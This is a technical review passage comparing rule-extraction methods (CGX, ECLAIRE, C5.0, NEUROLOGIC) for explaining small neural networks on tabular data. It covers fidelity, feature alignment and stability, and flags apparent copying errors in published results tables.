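| Breast cancer, receptor status | 97.9% | 1.0 |
| XOR | 96.6% | 0 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 91.2% | 0.5 |
| MAGIC | 86.3% | 1.1 |
| FICO | just over 70% | 1.3 |

The two hardest tasks have the largest gains, but the easiest has a gain almost as large as MAGIC's. If difficulty had no effect, a random ordering of the five gains would fit the claim at least this well about 12% of the time. With only five tasks and such small gains, the pattern is at most suggestive.

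The 2021 results don't fit the claim well either. ECLAIRE's largest advantage over PedC5.0 was on XOR, which was easy for the network, and it did worse than PedC5.0 on Letters, where the network's accuracy was 95%. A task that is easy for the network can be hard for the algorithm that learns the surrogate. The fidelity of a good black-box surrogate is a better guide to whether using the hidden layers is worth the trouble than the network's error rate.

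### Doubtful figures in the CGX table

Several entries in the table by Hemker and colleagues look wrong. On receptor status, they give C5.0 a fidelity of 89.3 ± 1%, while the 2021 paper gives 93.0 ± 1.2%. Nearly all their other figures for C5.0 and ECLAIRE match the 2021 paper, so these results look reused, although they describe running the baselines themselves. The 2021 paper's value for the neighbouring tumour-type task is exactly 89.3 ± 1%, which suggests a copying error. A network accuracy of 97.9% and a rule accuracy of 92.7% also imply a fidelity of at least 90.6%, which supports the view that 89.3% is wrong.

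On FICO, the fidelity and accuracy of C5.0 and ECLAIRE appear to be swapped:

| Method on FICO | Fidelity as printed | Accuracy as printed | Fidelity if swapped | Accuracy if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 72.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| ECLAIRE | 66.5% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 66.5% |

According to the printed figures, both methods extracted rules with more than 80% accuracy from a network with just over 70% accuracy. The other five rule sets on this task had accuracies between 65% and 71%. Swapping the columns makes both methods' results consistent with the others and reduces CGX-dec's lead over ECLAIRE from 25.9 points to 7.5.

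The spreads of 0.1 and 0.2 for CGX on FICO are also surprisingly small. If each test set contained a fifth of the 10,459 applicants, chance alone would make fidelity vary by about 0.6 points between splits. This discrepancy matters because FICO is the only task on which the gain from hidden layers clearly exceeds the reported spreads.

The MAGIC results contain a smaller inconsistency. Both CGX versions average 11.6 conditions, even though CGX-dec has more rules. CGX-dec keeps all of CGX-ped's rules, so any rules it adds must also add conditions.

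If the ECLAIRE figures are reused, comparisons between ECLAIRE and CGX also involve different networks. The XOR figures show this, because CGX-ped's accuracy and fidelity imply that the networks it imitated were right on at most 95.7% of inputs on average, while those in the 2021 paper were right on 96.6%. Differences of about a point between the two papers therefore mean little. The comparison between CGX-ped and CGX-dec doesn't have this problem.

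### Using the same features

A surrogate can match the network's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a loan network uses only income, but income and house price always rise together in the data. A surrogate that uses only house price could have perfect fidelity on every test set from the same source. But it would mislead an applicant who asked whether moving to a cheaper house would change the decision.

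Hemker and colleagues call this problem one of feature alignment. They rank the features by their importance in the surrogate and compare the ranking with one for the network, using a score called ranked biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over d of p^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of features that the two lists have in common in their top d places, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A lower p gives more weight to the top of the list. Suppose the network's order is income, debt, age, and p is 0.5. A surrogate with the order debt, income, age has the wrong feature in first place, so A_1 is 0 and the score over three places is 0.375. A surrogate with the order income, age, debt scores 0.75. Identical lists score 0.875 over three places, and their score approaches 1 as the lists get longer.

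CGX-dec had a higher score than ECLAIRE on every dataset. But the ranking for the network came from SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributes to individual answers. Those estimates can be wrong, and correlated features are a known difficulty for both methods, so a high score shows only that two explanations agree. A more direct check is to change one feature at a time and see whether the network and the surrogate respond alike, which requires only querying the two models.

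On an artificial task, the analyst already knows which features matter. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in the rules extracted for the XOR task. ECLAIRE's rules rarely used any but the first two features, while many of the rules from REM-D and the DeepRED variant relied on irrelevant ones. This problem was not apparent from the fidelity of those two methods, which was about 88% for both.

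### Getting the same rules twice

An explanation is also hard to trust if rerunning the method on the same network produces different rules. Hemker and colleagues call a method stable if it gives identical rules whatever the random seed. When they kept the network and data fixed and changed only the seed used for extraction, CGX returned the same rules each time, but ECLAIRE did not.

Stability in this sense differs from the consistency that Andrews and his co-authors described, which compares rules from separately trained networks. A stable method isn't necessarily accurate, because it can return the same wrong rule every time. Rules can also vary between runs without being wrong, because a network can have two equally short rule sets that both match it exactly. When rules change between runs, the analyst should check whether the versions give the same answers, because if they don't, at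 least one of them doesn't match the network.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These head-to-head results date from 2021 and 2023 and all come from small feedforward networks on tabular data. There appears to be no newer comparison on such networks that runs the same rule learner with and without access to the hidden layers. The Pando experiment from 2026 comes closest in design, but it tested language models.

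*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest recent benchmark. Its method searches for hidden units whose activations separate one class from the others, builds rules from those units, and then describes the units in terms of the inputs. For the small benchmarks, it used the last hidden layer and C5.0 to generate the descriptions. The next table compares its fidelity with that of CGX-ped, the strongest 2023 black-box method on most of these tasks.

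| Task | NEUROLOGIC | CGX-ped |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 90.3 ± 1.6% | 92.4 ± 1.1% |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.7 ± 1.4% | 93.7 ± 1.1% |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 92.0 ± 3.5% | 89.1 ± 3.6% |
| MAGIC | 90.8 ± 0.7% | 90.4 ± 1.7% |

Each method does better on two tasks, and the average difference is close to zero. The comparison is rough because the networks may differ, but it doesn't suggest that newer decompositional methods perform better.

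Geng and colleagues repeat the doubtful 89.3% for C5.0 on receptor status. Their CGX figures are those of CGX-ped for tumour type and CGX-dec for receptor status and MAGIC. They also list the total number of conditions in CGX's and ECLAIRE's rule sets as the average rule length. This makes CGX's tumour-type rules look ten times as long as NEUROLOGIC's, at 27.8 conditions against 2.7. Dividing the total by CGX's 5.2 rules gives about 5.3 conditions per rule, so they are actually about twice as long.

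*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares only decompositional methods and measures only accuracy. Its most informative result is on the harder version of XOR, where the answer depends on three features. The Weka tree, trained on the true labels, was right on only 52.3% of cases, while rules extracted through the hidden layer were right on 81–83%. This gap may not show an advantage to using the network's internals, since the original XOR results also seemed to show one until someone tried a different black-box learner. A premise with conditions on all three relevant features covers an eighth of the inputs, all with the same correct answer, so BRS or CGX-ped might find it, though nobody appears to have run either on this task.
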